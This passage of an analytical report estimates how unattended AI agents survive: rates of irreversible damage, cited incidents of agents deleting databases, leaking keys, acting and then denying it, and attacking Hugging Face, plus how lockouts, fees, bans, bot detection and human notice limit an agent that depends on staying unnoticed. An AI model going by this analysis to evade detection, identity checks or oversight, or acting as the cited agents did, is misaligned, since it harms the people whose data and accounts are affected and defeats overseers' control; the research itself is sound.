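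An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can mislead when used in later calculations, and that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting answers. After 3,000 clean attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit on r is 0.1 per cent, which gives the agent with p = 5 per cent a 14 per cent chance of completing a hundred tasks. If every value of r was equally likely beforehand, the same attempts give an average estimate of 0.033 per cent for r, and the agent's chance becomes 51 per cent. Averaging the chance of success over all the values that r might still have, as Winkler and colleagues advise, gives about 60 per cent.

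The bound also assumes that the risk stays the same and that the evaluator would notice ruin. One of Eubanks's imaginary environments is safe on every odd-numbered turn except odd multiples of 999. An agent that acts on each odd turn would survive 499 turns, which gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent, and then die on its next one. Ruin can also go unnoticed. An agent that leaked its access key an hour ago still has a clean record if nobody has detected the leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked before treating zero events as reassuring.

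Looking only at survivors makes the error worse. Of 1,000 agents with r = 0.1 per cent, about 50 would still be running after 3,000 attempts each. Someone who examined only those 50 would count 150,000 attempts without ruin and conclude that r was below 0.002 per cent, a fiftieth of its true value. An agent that estimates r from its own history has the same problem, because a running agent's history never contains ruin. A sound estimate requires tracking agents chosen in advance, including those that stop.

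## How often do agents cause damage that cannot be undone?

Little of the published evidence on damage by agents comes from this kind of tracking. Most of it comes from news reports, users' complaints and tests with planted traps, and it covers irreversible errors of all sorts. Whether such an error also ruins the agent depends on whether the agent can continue without what it lost.

| Loss | When it would be ruin for an unattended agent |
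|---|---|
| Its own files and configuration | When the agent cannot start or work without them and nothing outside it puts them back |
| Money | When the balance no longer covers the next unavoidable bill |
| Credentials | When the agent cannot get back into an essential account, or somebody uses a leaked key to empty or take over that account |
| Other people's data | Only indirectly, when someone responds by shutting the agent down |

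*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that destroyed part of its own configuration. A researcher who did not own the agent pressed it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its whole local mail setup instead. It lost access to its email until its owner reinstalled the software by hand, and the secret email remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. Setting up the agents' email accounts had required a lot of human help, so an unattended agent that depended on email might never have recovered.

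The agents in that study could also edit their own operating instructions and memory, which the framework adds to the model's input on every turn. A bad edit therefore affects every later attempt, and the agent has to notice the mistake while following the instructions it damaged.

Damage from spending mistakes can build more slowly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database without warning the developer. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A company can absorb that loss, but the OpenLife agents started with $600, which the database alone would have used up in less than two months.

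An agent can lose a credential by deleting or exposing it. In another case from the same collection, an agent trying to fix a connection error read secret keys from a local file and sent them to an outside service's logs.

Agents attract the most attention when they delete other people's data, but this does the least direct harm to the agent, because its own program still runs as before. News coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often agents irreversibly damage themselves.

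### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software. He said the agent deleted his database even though he had told it to change nothing without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025).

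The agent's wrong advice would have mattered more without a person there to overrule it. An unattended agent that believed its data was gone would have had no reason to try the rollback, so a recoverable error could have become a permanent loss.

The second database belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both the live database and the backups stored with it by sending a single request to the hosting company Railway. The deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and extended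 its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

Both owners got their data back, although the disruption could not be reversed. In both cases a person arranged the recovery from data that the agent had not destroyed. The PocketOS backups that the agent could reach were lost along with the database. An agent that deleted its own storage would stop running, so it would need a copy that its own keys could not delete and another program to restore that copy.

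Vanlightly describes a similar loss on a smaller scale, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was only experimenting with it.

### Why issue reports give no rate

Al Hasan and Biswas searched systematically for such cases in 16,586 GitHub issues, which are problem reports from users, covering 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use.

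An incident could belong to several categories. In 134 incidents, an agent carried out destructive operations, which Al Hasan and Biswas define as irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorization. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, erasing 23 days of work. Leaked secrets were involved in 44 incidents, and in 24 the agent damaged the operating system or the process for deploying software. This last category is the closest to ruin for an agent that runs on the machine it is changing.

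The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. Fewer may have been irreversible, because a "high" rating covers severe failures that people could recover from with a lot of manual work.

These numbers don't give a value for r, because nobody knows how many attempts produced them. The 134 destructive operations would mean about one destructive session in 7,500 if they came from a million sessions with coding agents, but about one in 750,000 if they came from a hundred million. They make up 0.8 per cent of the 16,586 issues, but that is a share of complaints rather than of sessions. People file issues because something went wrong, which inflates the share, but many people who lose files never file one and a leaked key may go unnoticed, which lowers it.

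The reports show that agents cause this damage in everyday work, with no attacker involved. Over 65 per cent of the incidents arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. An agent that maintains its own machine would spend much of its time on these tasks.

### How often agents act when they should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair were almost identical, but one contained a reason not to act, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should have acted, but only 59.1 per cent when they should have stopped.

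Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated bank account held too little money. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of failures came after the agent had seen it.

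Agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that called for such an action and 61.8 per cent of those that called only for information. Open-weight models stopped correctly less often than proprietary ones (53.1 compared with 62.4 per cent), which is a disadvantage for an agent that has to run without a provider.

Half of these tasks contained a trap, so the results are not failure rates for ordinary work. Liu and colleagues also scored the runs as if a user were present. They counted it as a failure when an agent stopped without explaining why, which happened in 17.8 per cent of the runs, although an unattended agent that stops silently has done no damage. They counted a request for clarification as a success, but an unattended agent would wait indefinitely for an answer.

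Agents also damage work that is already correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which the agent had either inherited a correct result or just produced one. The agent then encountered a false claim that this work had caused a later problem. It could find evidence that supported the work, but it could not get the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

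Across 14 models, agents damaged the work in anywhere from 12.5 per cent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement for its security certificate but removed the certificate's setting anyway, taking the site's secure connection offline. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame before doing the damage, while the strongest often did it after finding the evidence that supported their work.

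A retry loop could create the same situation without anyone accusing the agent. When a verifier rejects a correct result, the agent in effect receives a message that its work has failed and that it should try again. A simple calculation of retries counts a false rejection as one extra attempt, but here the correct result might also be lost. Mao and colleagues did not test rejections by a verifier, but they found more harm when the agent was working in a loop towards a goal than when it was continuing a long task. On average, 36.8 per cent of the follow-up checks failed in the first case and 12.1 per cent in the second.

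Agents sometimes take the right action on the wrong target. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and postal code to the customer service simulation τ-bench. When a search returned the added customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of the conversations.

In a second set of tasks, every action was irreversible, and the search displayed one matching record but gave the total as two. The 36 older agents acted anyway in 54 per cent of runs. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked at the second record and never acted. But when the search returned one record and no sign of another, the newest models acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Better models can therefore avoid many of these errors, but only if the search results show that another record exists.

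### How a retry does harm

In each case so far, the damage came from a single bad decision. Retrying adds another source of damage, because a failed attempt may have done part of its work before it failed.

Suppose an agent writes a short program that pays for a server, creates an account on it and installs some software. The payment and the account succeed, but the installation fails. The program stops, and the agent sees only an error message. It corrects the faulty line and runs the whole program again, which pays for a second server. An ordinary programming mistake can therefore cause a duplicate purchase, even when nothing has crashed and no message has been lost.

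An agent that pays $20 for a server each time it attempts the installation could make 30 attempts with $600. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of such agents would run out of money before they succeeded, even though no single attempt was dangerous.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents do harm after code fails partway through. In 13,988 recorded runs from AppWorld's simulated apps, they found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after at least one "write", a call that changes something, such as an order or a payment. In 70.6 per cent of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again.

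Repeating a write is not always harmful, so the researchers examined 200 cases. They replayed each run and compared the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. In 145 cases, they confirmed that part of the block had taken effect, and in 143 of these they could determine whether the agent then did harm. They counted a change as harmful if the task did not allow it.

The agent did harm in 30 of the 143 cases, or 21 per cent. The sample was split equally between cases from models released before 2025 and cases from later ones, but the older models accounted for nearly three quarters of the full set. After adjusting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimated a rate of 24.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15.6 to 34.4 per cent. In all 30 cases the harm remained at the end of the run.

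Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, as in the server example. In four, the agent deleted something that had existed before, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Clearing away the remains of a failed attempt is also risky, because agents sometimes emptied a shopping cart that the user had already filled, apparently to get a clean start.

Scaled up to the full set of cases, the sample implies roughly 310 harmful recoveries in the 13,988 runs, or about one for every 45 runs. Most would not ruin the agent, since it can usually survive a mistake such as ordering something twice. If one in a hundred of these recoveries did, r would be about 0.02 per cent, and an agent with p = 5 per cent would complete about 220 tasks on average before ruin. One in a hundred is an assumption, since nobody has measured the actual share.

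The sample has serious limits. One configuration of one small model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied 77 of the 143 cases, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases were in the shopping app, because the researchers' snapshots covered the file, mail and payment apps only partly. The agent did harm in 20 of 48 cases in which the databases did not confirm a partial effect, so the figures may miss a good deal of harm.

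The researchers also do not claim that the failed block caused all the harm. An agent that orders the wrong product after an error might have ordered it without one. Repeated effects are easier to attribute to the retry. They made up 15 of 17 harmful recoveries for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but only four of 11 for gpt-oss-20b. With a single configuration, it is impossible to tell whether the model or its surrounding program explains the difference.

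### Undoing the damage and preventing repeats

Backups and snapshots can restore files and databases. The Replit and PocketOS cases show that this can work, but not how often it does. Replit responded to its incident by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. An unattended agent can adopt part of this by testing changes on a copy of itself, but it still has to work on its live system because maintaining that system is part of its job.

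Restoring a snapshot can also make an agent repeat actions. If the agent made a payment this morning and is then restored from yesterday's snapshot, its files contain no record of the payment, so it may pay again. A log of outside actions, stored separately from the snapshot, would reduce this risk if the agent read it before acting.

Another option is to stage the writes, holding them back until the whole block has succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov consider this approach promising but did not test it. Staging suits changes that do not depend on one another. It would not help with the server, because the agent cannot install software on a machine it has not yet paid for.

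An agent can instead compensate for completed steps, for example by cancelling the first server. To do this, it must know which steps took effect, and an error message may not include that information. If it guesses wrong, it may cancel the server it needs.

Online services often prevent repeats with operation identifiers. The caller attaches an identifier to each operation, and if the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the earlier result instead of repeating the operation. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a small pilot in which gpt-oss-20b continued 17 partly failed runs. The model did harm in six runs without identifiers, five with them, and seven when the researchers also blocked every write that bypassed the system. These differences are too small to mean anything. The identifiers failed to prevent repeats because the model gave the same operation a new identifier, so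 the system treated it as new.

The surrounding program could instead create the identifier from the content of the call. The researchers found that this would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. It would have caught none of the six cases in which the agent made a new mistake. In 30 cases, it would also have matched writes that the task required. For instance, an agent that has emptied a cart may have to add the same product again. These results come from recorded runs, and an agent might have acted differently if the system had refused a call.

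Looking for repeated calls has the same weakness. A simple rule that flagged any repeat of a completed write found 75 per cent of the repeated effects in the whole sample, but only 41 per cent of all the harm.

### Gates before irreversible actions

A gate blocks an agent's dangerous action unless some condition holds. Mao and colleagues tested two gates and a written rule on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four different surrounding programs. The rule prohibited the agent from reversing or deleting verified work without new evidence it could check. The first gate blocked such actions until the agent cited this evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The second blocked them only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting a false accusation or ignoring evidence.

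| Measure | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% |
| Gate that responds to warning signs | 10.8% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the gates, and an unattended agent could easily add such a rule to its instructions. But all the accusations in this test were false, so a measure that blocked every correction would have scored perfectly. The results do not show how often the gates would stop an agent from repairing a real fault.

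*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports a preliminary test of a gate that checks whether an agent has the information, confirmed facts and permission an action requires. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, the gate blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75 to 92 per cent of the scenarios in which they were authorized to act.

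If these figures applied to every attempt, the gate would cut r to about a tenth while lowering p by at most a quarter, which would be well worth it. But a gate may block the same legitimate action every time, and an agent that needs that action to pay its rent would then have p = 0 for the task. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's gate blocks an action, the agent has to ask for clarification, make one limited check or hand the task over, and only the check is possible without a person.

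Asking a person to confirm an action does not guarantee a good decision either. The agent that wiped its mail setup asked first, and the researcher who had requested the deletion approved it again, although she did not own the agent.

Safer tools can prevent some errors without a gate. Zhao and colleagues changed the customer lookup so that it asked for the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents then completed almost as many tasks as they had when only one customer had that name, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully. But the service's operator has to make this change, and an unattended agent usually has to accept the tools a service offers.

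Making an action reversible can also encourage agents to take it. When the researchers gave 13 older agents a tool for undoing their actions, those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a notice of a second record, and 11 of them told the user about it in at most half of those runs. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and an unattended agent would have to notice it without help.

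### Losses that no remedy restores

Railway could restore the PocketOS database because it still had the data. A backup cannot recover money the agent has sent to someone else. The agent gets that money back only if the recipient agrees to return it or a bank or payment company intervenes. Staged writes and identifiers can prevent some duplicate payments, and a spending limit can cap the loss.

The damage from a leaked key can be only partly undone. If the agent learns of the leak, it can replace the key to prevent further use, but it cannot take back data that someone has already copied or money they have spent. If that person has changed the password, the agent may not be able to replace the key at all.

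Secrecy is the hardest loss to repair. If an agent depends on staying unnoticed, restoring its files after someone discovers it does not undo the discovery. The restored copy would have the same accounts and addresses, and possibly the same leaked keys, which could make it easier to find again.

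## How do online services respond to repeated attempts?

The companies whose services an agent uses see many of its failed attempts and may respond to them. For example, if a website locks an account after ten failed log-ins, an agent allowed unlimited retries gets only ten attempts to log in.

The table shows how different responses affect an agent with p = 5 per cent, which would otherwise need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success.

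| Response | Effect on retries | Example at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Attempts take longer | At one attempt an hour, 59 attempts take about two and a half days |
| Lockout | The number of attempts has a limit | Five attempts give a 23% chance of success, ten give 40% |
| Fee | Each failure costs money | At $0.50 per failure, the average cost before success is $9.50 |
| Loss of reputation | Each failure lowers p | If each failure cuts p by a tenth, unlimited attempts give a 40% chance |
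| Ban | An attempt may be the last | If 1% of attempts lead to a ban, success comes first 83% of the time |

### Throttling

Throttling, or rate limiting, makes a user wait between attempts but does not stop them. Companies that sell computing or access to models typically limit how many requests a customer can send per minute and refuse the rest until later. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an item in an older version of a security checklist for web developers, allows at most 100 failed log-ins an hour on one account. At that rate, the agent with p = 5 per cent could make its 59 attempts in under an hour, and an agent with p = 0.1 per cent could make its 2,995 in about 30 hours.

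Waiting between attempts matters more when a bill is due. If an agent can make one attempt a day for 30 days, it has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once when each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a 26 per cent chance when each has a 1 per cent chance.

Some services lengthen the wait after each failure. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency NIST wrote mainly for government services, suggests increasing the delay after each failed log-in, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. With the delay capped at an hour, 59 attempts would take less than two and a half days.

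A delay that keeps doubling is much harsher. If it starts at 30 seconds and has no upper limit, the agent can make 21 attempts in the first year and only three more in the following nine. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the agent has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding within one year and a 71 per cent chance within ten. Half of these agents would succeed within three days, but the mean waiting time is infinite, because each delay is twice as long as the last while the chance of needing it falls by only 5 per cent.

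### Lockouts

If a service allows n attempts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and extra time does not improve it.

| Attempts allowed | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |

NIST requires services to disable a password or other means of logging in after 100 consecutive failed attempts. Agencies may choose a lower limit, and many websites are stricter. An anonymous user asked ARIN, which allocates internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after five failures (*ACSP Suggestion 2020.16*, 2020).

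NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses as a compromise between blocking guesses and avoiding lockouts of legitimate users. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The limit therefore stops an agent that has lost its password but hardly affects one that has the right password and keeps mishandling the log-in page.

Under NIST's rules, a successful log-in should reset the count of failed attempts, so a lockout depends on how many failures occur in a row. Suppose an agent needs to log in once a day and each try has an even chance of working. It would almost never reach a limit of 100 failures. With a limit of five, it has a 3 per cent chance of a lockout each day and a 39 per cent chance of getting through 30 days without one.

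How much a lockout harms the agent depends on how the lock ends. A related NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, lets organisations lock the account for a fixed period, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next try or notify an administrator. The standard notes that most automatic lockouts are temporary. Temporary lockouts are a form of throttling. If every five failures trigger a half-hour lock, the agent with p = 5 per cent spends about five and a half hours locked out over its 59 attempts.

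A lock that only a person can release is closer to ruin, because the agent would have to persuade an administrator that it owns the account, and doing so could reveal that no person is using it. A stranger's failed log-ins also count towards the limit, so the agent may be locked out even if it did nothing wrong. NIST suggests several ways for services to reduce this risk, but one is to require a test for bots before each log-in, which would create another problem for the agent.

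### Fees for failed payments

When someone pays by card, the merchant asks the customer's bank to approve the payment, and the bank may decline. Visa and Mastercard let merchants try again but charge them for excessive retries. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* gives these figures for the United States:

| Network | Retries without a fee | Fee for each further retry |
|---|---|---|
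| Visa | 20 in 30 days | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Mastercard | 10 in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days | $0.50 |

Visa once let merchants retry a declined transaction only four times in 16 days, but merchants often went far beyond that, as Visa acknowledged when it announced a limit of 15 retries in 30 days and a fee for exceeding it. Visa raised the limit to 20 in May 2025, according to *When can I retry a declined transaction?*, a notice from the payment company Checkout.com. It increased the cross-border fee from $0.15 to $0.25 in April 2026, according to another Checkout.com notice, *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026).

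These fees would not stop a persistent agent. Suppose each of an agent's attempts to collect payment for a sale has a 5 per cent chance of success. If it makes all its attempts within 30 days, it pays for about seven retries on average, which costs $0.68 within the country or $1.70 across borders. If the chance of success is 0.1 per cent, the cost rises to about $98 or $245, which would be a large part of a small agent's budget. Blockchains may offer no free allowance for failed attempts. On Ethereum, for instance, the sender pays a fee even when a transaction fails during execution.

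When an agent pays for its server by card, the merchant owes any retry fees the card networks charge, which gives the merchant a reason to cut the agent off. TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees* (2026), a notice from a Canadian bank to merchants, describes repeated declines as a typical sign of fraudsters testing card numbers. It advises merchants to block cards with many attempts, for example by preventing ten declines on one card within 24 hours. A merchant could easily mistake an honest agent that keeps entering the wrong expiry date for a fraudster.

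The card networks also distinguish failures that a retry might fix from those it cannot. Visa's *Updates to rules for declined transaction resubmission* describes a system introduced in April 2020 that sorts declines into four categories. If the card is lost or stolen or the account is closed, the merchant must never try that card again, and PayPal lists a fee for every retry. If the balance is too low, the merchant may try later. If the details are wrong, the merchant should get new details before retrying. Mastercard's codes for insufficient funds include a recommended wait of between one hour and ten days.

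For an agent that sells things, this information is probably worth more than the fees. A code for a closed account, for example, immediately shows that p is zero. In February 2026, TD also raised its fee from 5 to 78 cents for resubmitting a Mastercard payment against the network's advice.

### Loss of reputation

A service or its users may treat an agent worse after each failure without ever excluding it. Suppose the agent's chance of success per attempt starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth after each failure, to 4.5 per cent, then 4.05 per cent and so on. Even with unlimited attempts, the agent has about a 40 per cent chance of ever succeeding, the same as with ten attempts at the original rate. In general, if each failure removes a share d of the remaining success rate, unlimited attempts give about the same chance of success as 1/d attempts at the original rate. If d is 1 per cent,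 that is about 100 attempts.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of their messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, these limits are 5 and 15 complaints a day. Delivery gets worse as complaints rise, so a later message is less likely to be read even if it is better written.

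Google permanently classifies anyone who sends about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a single day as a bulk sender. If a bulk sender's complaint rate exceeds 0.3 per cent, Google will not help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. An agent can therefore repair some of the damage by waiting, if it can do without the emails in the meantime.

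An agent looking for work would probably send far fewer messages, but Google's *Email sender guidelines* apply the 0.3 per cent limit on spam complaints to small senders too. If each email has a 1 per cent chance of bringing in a job, the agent needs to send 299 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one job. One complaint among those 299 emails would exceed the limit. The penalties that Google describes in most detail are for bulk senders, so one complaint may do a small sender little harm.

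Reputation can also depend on other people's behaviour. Visa monitors the ratio of fraud reports and disputes to card payments for both merchants and the banks that process their payments. According to PayPal's *April 2026 RELEASE GUIDE* (2026), a merchant with a ratio of 0.5 per cent or more faces fines of $4 or $8 per case, but only if its bank has also exceeded Visa's limits. Whether an agent is fined could therefore depend on which bank it uses, even if its record is the same.

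On freelance and sales platforms, customers give the scores. False passes do more harm there, because a client who receives bad work may leave a bad review. The agent from the earlier example, which had eight false passes for every real success, would struggle to get another job after a few bad reviews.

### Bans and identity checks

A ban affects the agent's odds just as ruin does if the agent needs the service. If each attempt has probability p of success and b of a ban, the agent succeeds before being banned with probability p/(p + b).

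A ban matters less if other companies offer the same service. Suppose five hosting companies each allow a new customer five attempts before banning it permanently. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once with one company, but a 72 per cent chance across all five. This advantage shrinks if the companies share information or use the same fraud detection. A single company may also close every account it believes belongs to the same user, so extra accounts there would not protect the agent.

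Some services prohibit automated agents even if they have made no failed attempts. eBay's terms from 20 February 2026 banned unauthorised "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any automated process that places orders without human review, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports that eBay wanted to protect human buyers' experience and prevent harm from uncontrolled bots.

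eBay's ban exempted agents with prior permission, and MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* gives OpenAI's as an example. OpenAI could negotiate permission as a partner of eBay, but an unattended agent, whose orders nobody reviews, would have to ask for it itself.

Identity checks can also stop an agent before its first real attempt. Phone verification was one of the obstacles that kept the OpenLife agents from opening accounts without help. NIST's rules for confirming a log-in through a second device would cause similar trouble because they forbid sending codes by email, make each code expire after ten minutes, and do not reset the count of failures when the user requests a new code. An agent that has a phone number but wakes only once an hour could miss every code.

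### How often websites stop automated visitors

A rule against agents has little effect if the service cannot recognise them or does not try. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites using four configurations of automated browsers. They found that 7 to 15 per cent of sites blocked the browser, depending on the configuration, and attributed 82 per cent of the blocks to bot detection.

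The difference in blocking rates between sites came mostly from the companies that deliver their pages. Sites served through Cloudflare blocked 37 per cent of the time and those served through Akamai 26 per cent. For providers that do not turn on bot detection by default, the rate ranged from zero to 16 per cent. If one site blocks an agent, many others that use the same provider may therefore block it too.

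The researchers visited each site about once per configuration, so these figures cover reading a page, not opening an account or paying. They suggest that most of the public web remains open to automated readers. But 46 per cent of the sites looked for features that only automated browsers have, and far fewer blocked anyone. The sites that already look for these features could probably become stricter without much new technology.

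Sites may already be blocking automated browsers more often. Gundelach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 2.9 per cent of 10,000 popular sites blocked one type of automated browser. In their own study, the rate for that type was 15 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different site lists and methods.

Results for AI agents are just as uneven. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested several kinds of bot against common defences on purpose-built websites. A few agents got past every defence, but results for other tools and models varied widely. The tests ran from a university network, and the researchers suspect that its good reputation made some defences more lenient, so an agent on an ordinary rented server might do worse.

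*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that common sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary intermittently show automated visitors a CAPTCHA or refuse them access. Some benchmark evaluations count this as a failure by the agent, and others do not report it. A success rate that leaves out these cases overstates p for an agent that has to use those sites every week.

### Attempts that no service counts

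Many attempts involve no outside service. An agent can rewrite a program, run its tests or redraft an email on its own machine any number of times without being throttled or banned. Much of the evidence that retries work comes from tasks of this kind. For example, the DeepSeek agent made 250 attempts at each software bug, and repeated failures had no added consequences.

Lockouts limit retries less when an agent can check its own work. A service counts only the attempts it receives, so the agent can make most of its attempts in private and submit only the ones that pass its checks. If 5 per cent of its drafts are good and the service allows five submissions, an agent that submits drafts without checking them has a 23 per cent chance of success.

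With checks as poor as in the earlier example, about 11 per cent of submissions are good, and the chance that five attempts include a good one rises to 44 per cent. If the checks accept only 1 per cent of wrong results, about 83 per cent of submissions are good, and five attempts are practically certain to include one. A limit on attempts therefore matters much less to an agent with good checks.

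The agent can check whether a form is complete or a program runs, but it can't tell in advance whether a bank will approve a payment or a client will like a proposal. Private attempts are therefore most useful for the survival tasks that depend least on other people.

### Example: moving to a new server

Suppose an agent has money and a phone number, but its hosting company will close in 30 days. To move to another company, it must log in to the account that holds its money, get the new company to accept it as a customer, confirm its phone number, pay by card and install its software. The limits in the table are assumptions, though they resemble the real rules above.

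| Step | Limit | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the payment account | 10 attempts, then a lock that only a person can release | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Apply to the hosting company | One application a day for 20 days | 64% | 99% | practically 100% |
| Confirm the phone number | 5 attempts | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| Pay by card | The company blocks the card after 10 declines | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
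| Install the software | None; ten minutes per attempt for nine days | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| All five steps | | 2% | 53% | 97% |

Without these limits, each agent would almost certainly succeed at every step, given enough time. The limits barely reduce the strongest agent's chance of success, but they make the weakest agent, the kind that retries are supposed to help, almost always fail.

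Ordinary months are easier, because the agent only has to log in and pay. If the same limits apply each time, an agent that succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts at each step has an 80 per cent chance of getting through a month and about a 7 per cent chance of getting through a year. If it succeeds on 50 per cent of its attempts, its chance of getting through a year is 98 per cent.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, that the agent has only one company available, and that it checks nothing before submitting anything. Its chances would be better with several suitable companies and worse if its card no longer worked, since p for the payment would then be zero at every company that required a card. An agent that compared the card number and expiry date with its records could raise p for the payment considerably, and a stored copy of the right password would do the same for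 the log-in.

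## How long do an agent's failures go unnoticed?

Services apply most lockouts and fees automatically. People are slower to notice a struggling agent, but its failures can leave traces in logs, bills and inboxes, and each further attempt may add to them. If somebody notices each attempt with probability d, regardless of the other attempts, the chance that somebody has noticed the agent after n attempts is

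1 − (1 − d)^n

This is 63 per cent after 100 attempts at d = 1 per cent, after 1,000 attempts at d = 0.1 per cent, and after 10,000 attempts at d = 0.01 per cent. An agent that makes an attempt every ten minutes reaches 10,000 in about ten weeks.

If the run ended the first time somebody noticed the agent, d would have the same effect as the ruin rate r. At d = 1 per cent, an agent with p = 0.1 per cent would succeed before being noticed only 9 per cent of the time, because it needs so many attempts.

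In practice, d is unlikely to be constant. Suppose d is 2 per cent for half of all systems, nobody watches the other half, and an agent works on one system without knowing which kind it is. The average d is 1 per cent, but the chance of notice after 100 attempts is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if d were 1 per cent for every system. It never exceeds 50 per cent, however many attempts the agent makes.

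Weak signals can also add up. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, no single early probe was suspicious enough to trigger escalation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system with discovering the attack by correlating many signals. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of causing a minor warning, and defenders react to the third warning, the chance that they have reacted is 32 per cent after 100 attempts and 94 per cent after 300. An agent that nobody has noticed in 100 attempts may therefore be much closer to discovery than when it started.

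Repeated failure may also make an agent behave more conspicuously. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that agents could become more likely to join the unauthorised activity as their task got harder and as they reasoned for longer. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An agent that keeps trying may therefore raise d as well as n.

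Defenders can raise d too. SANS recommends planting fake accounts, credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones and any use of them is a strong warning. If such traps raised d from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the average number of attempts before someone notices would fall from 1,000 to 100.

### Notice, identification and removal

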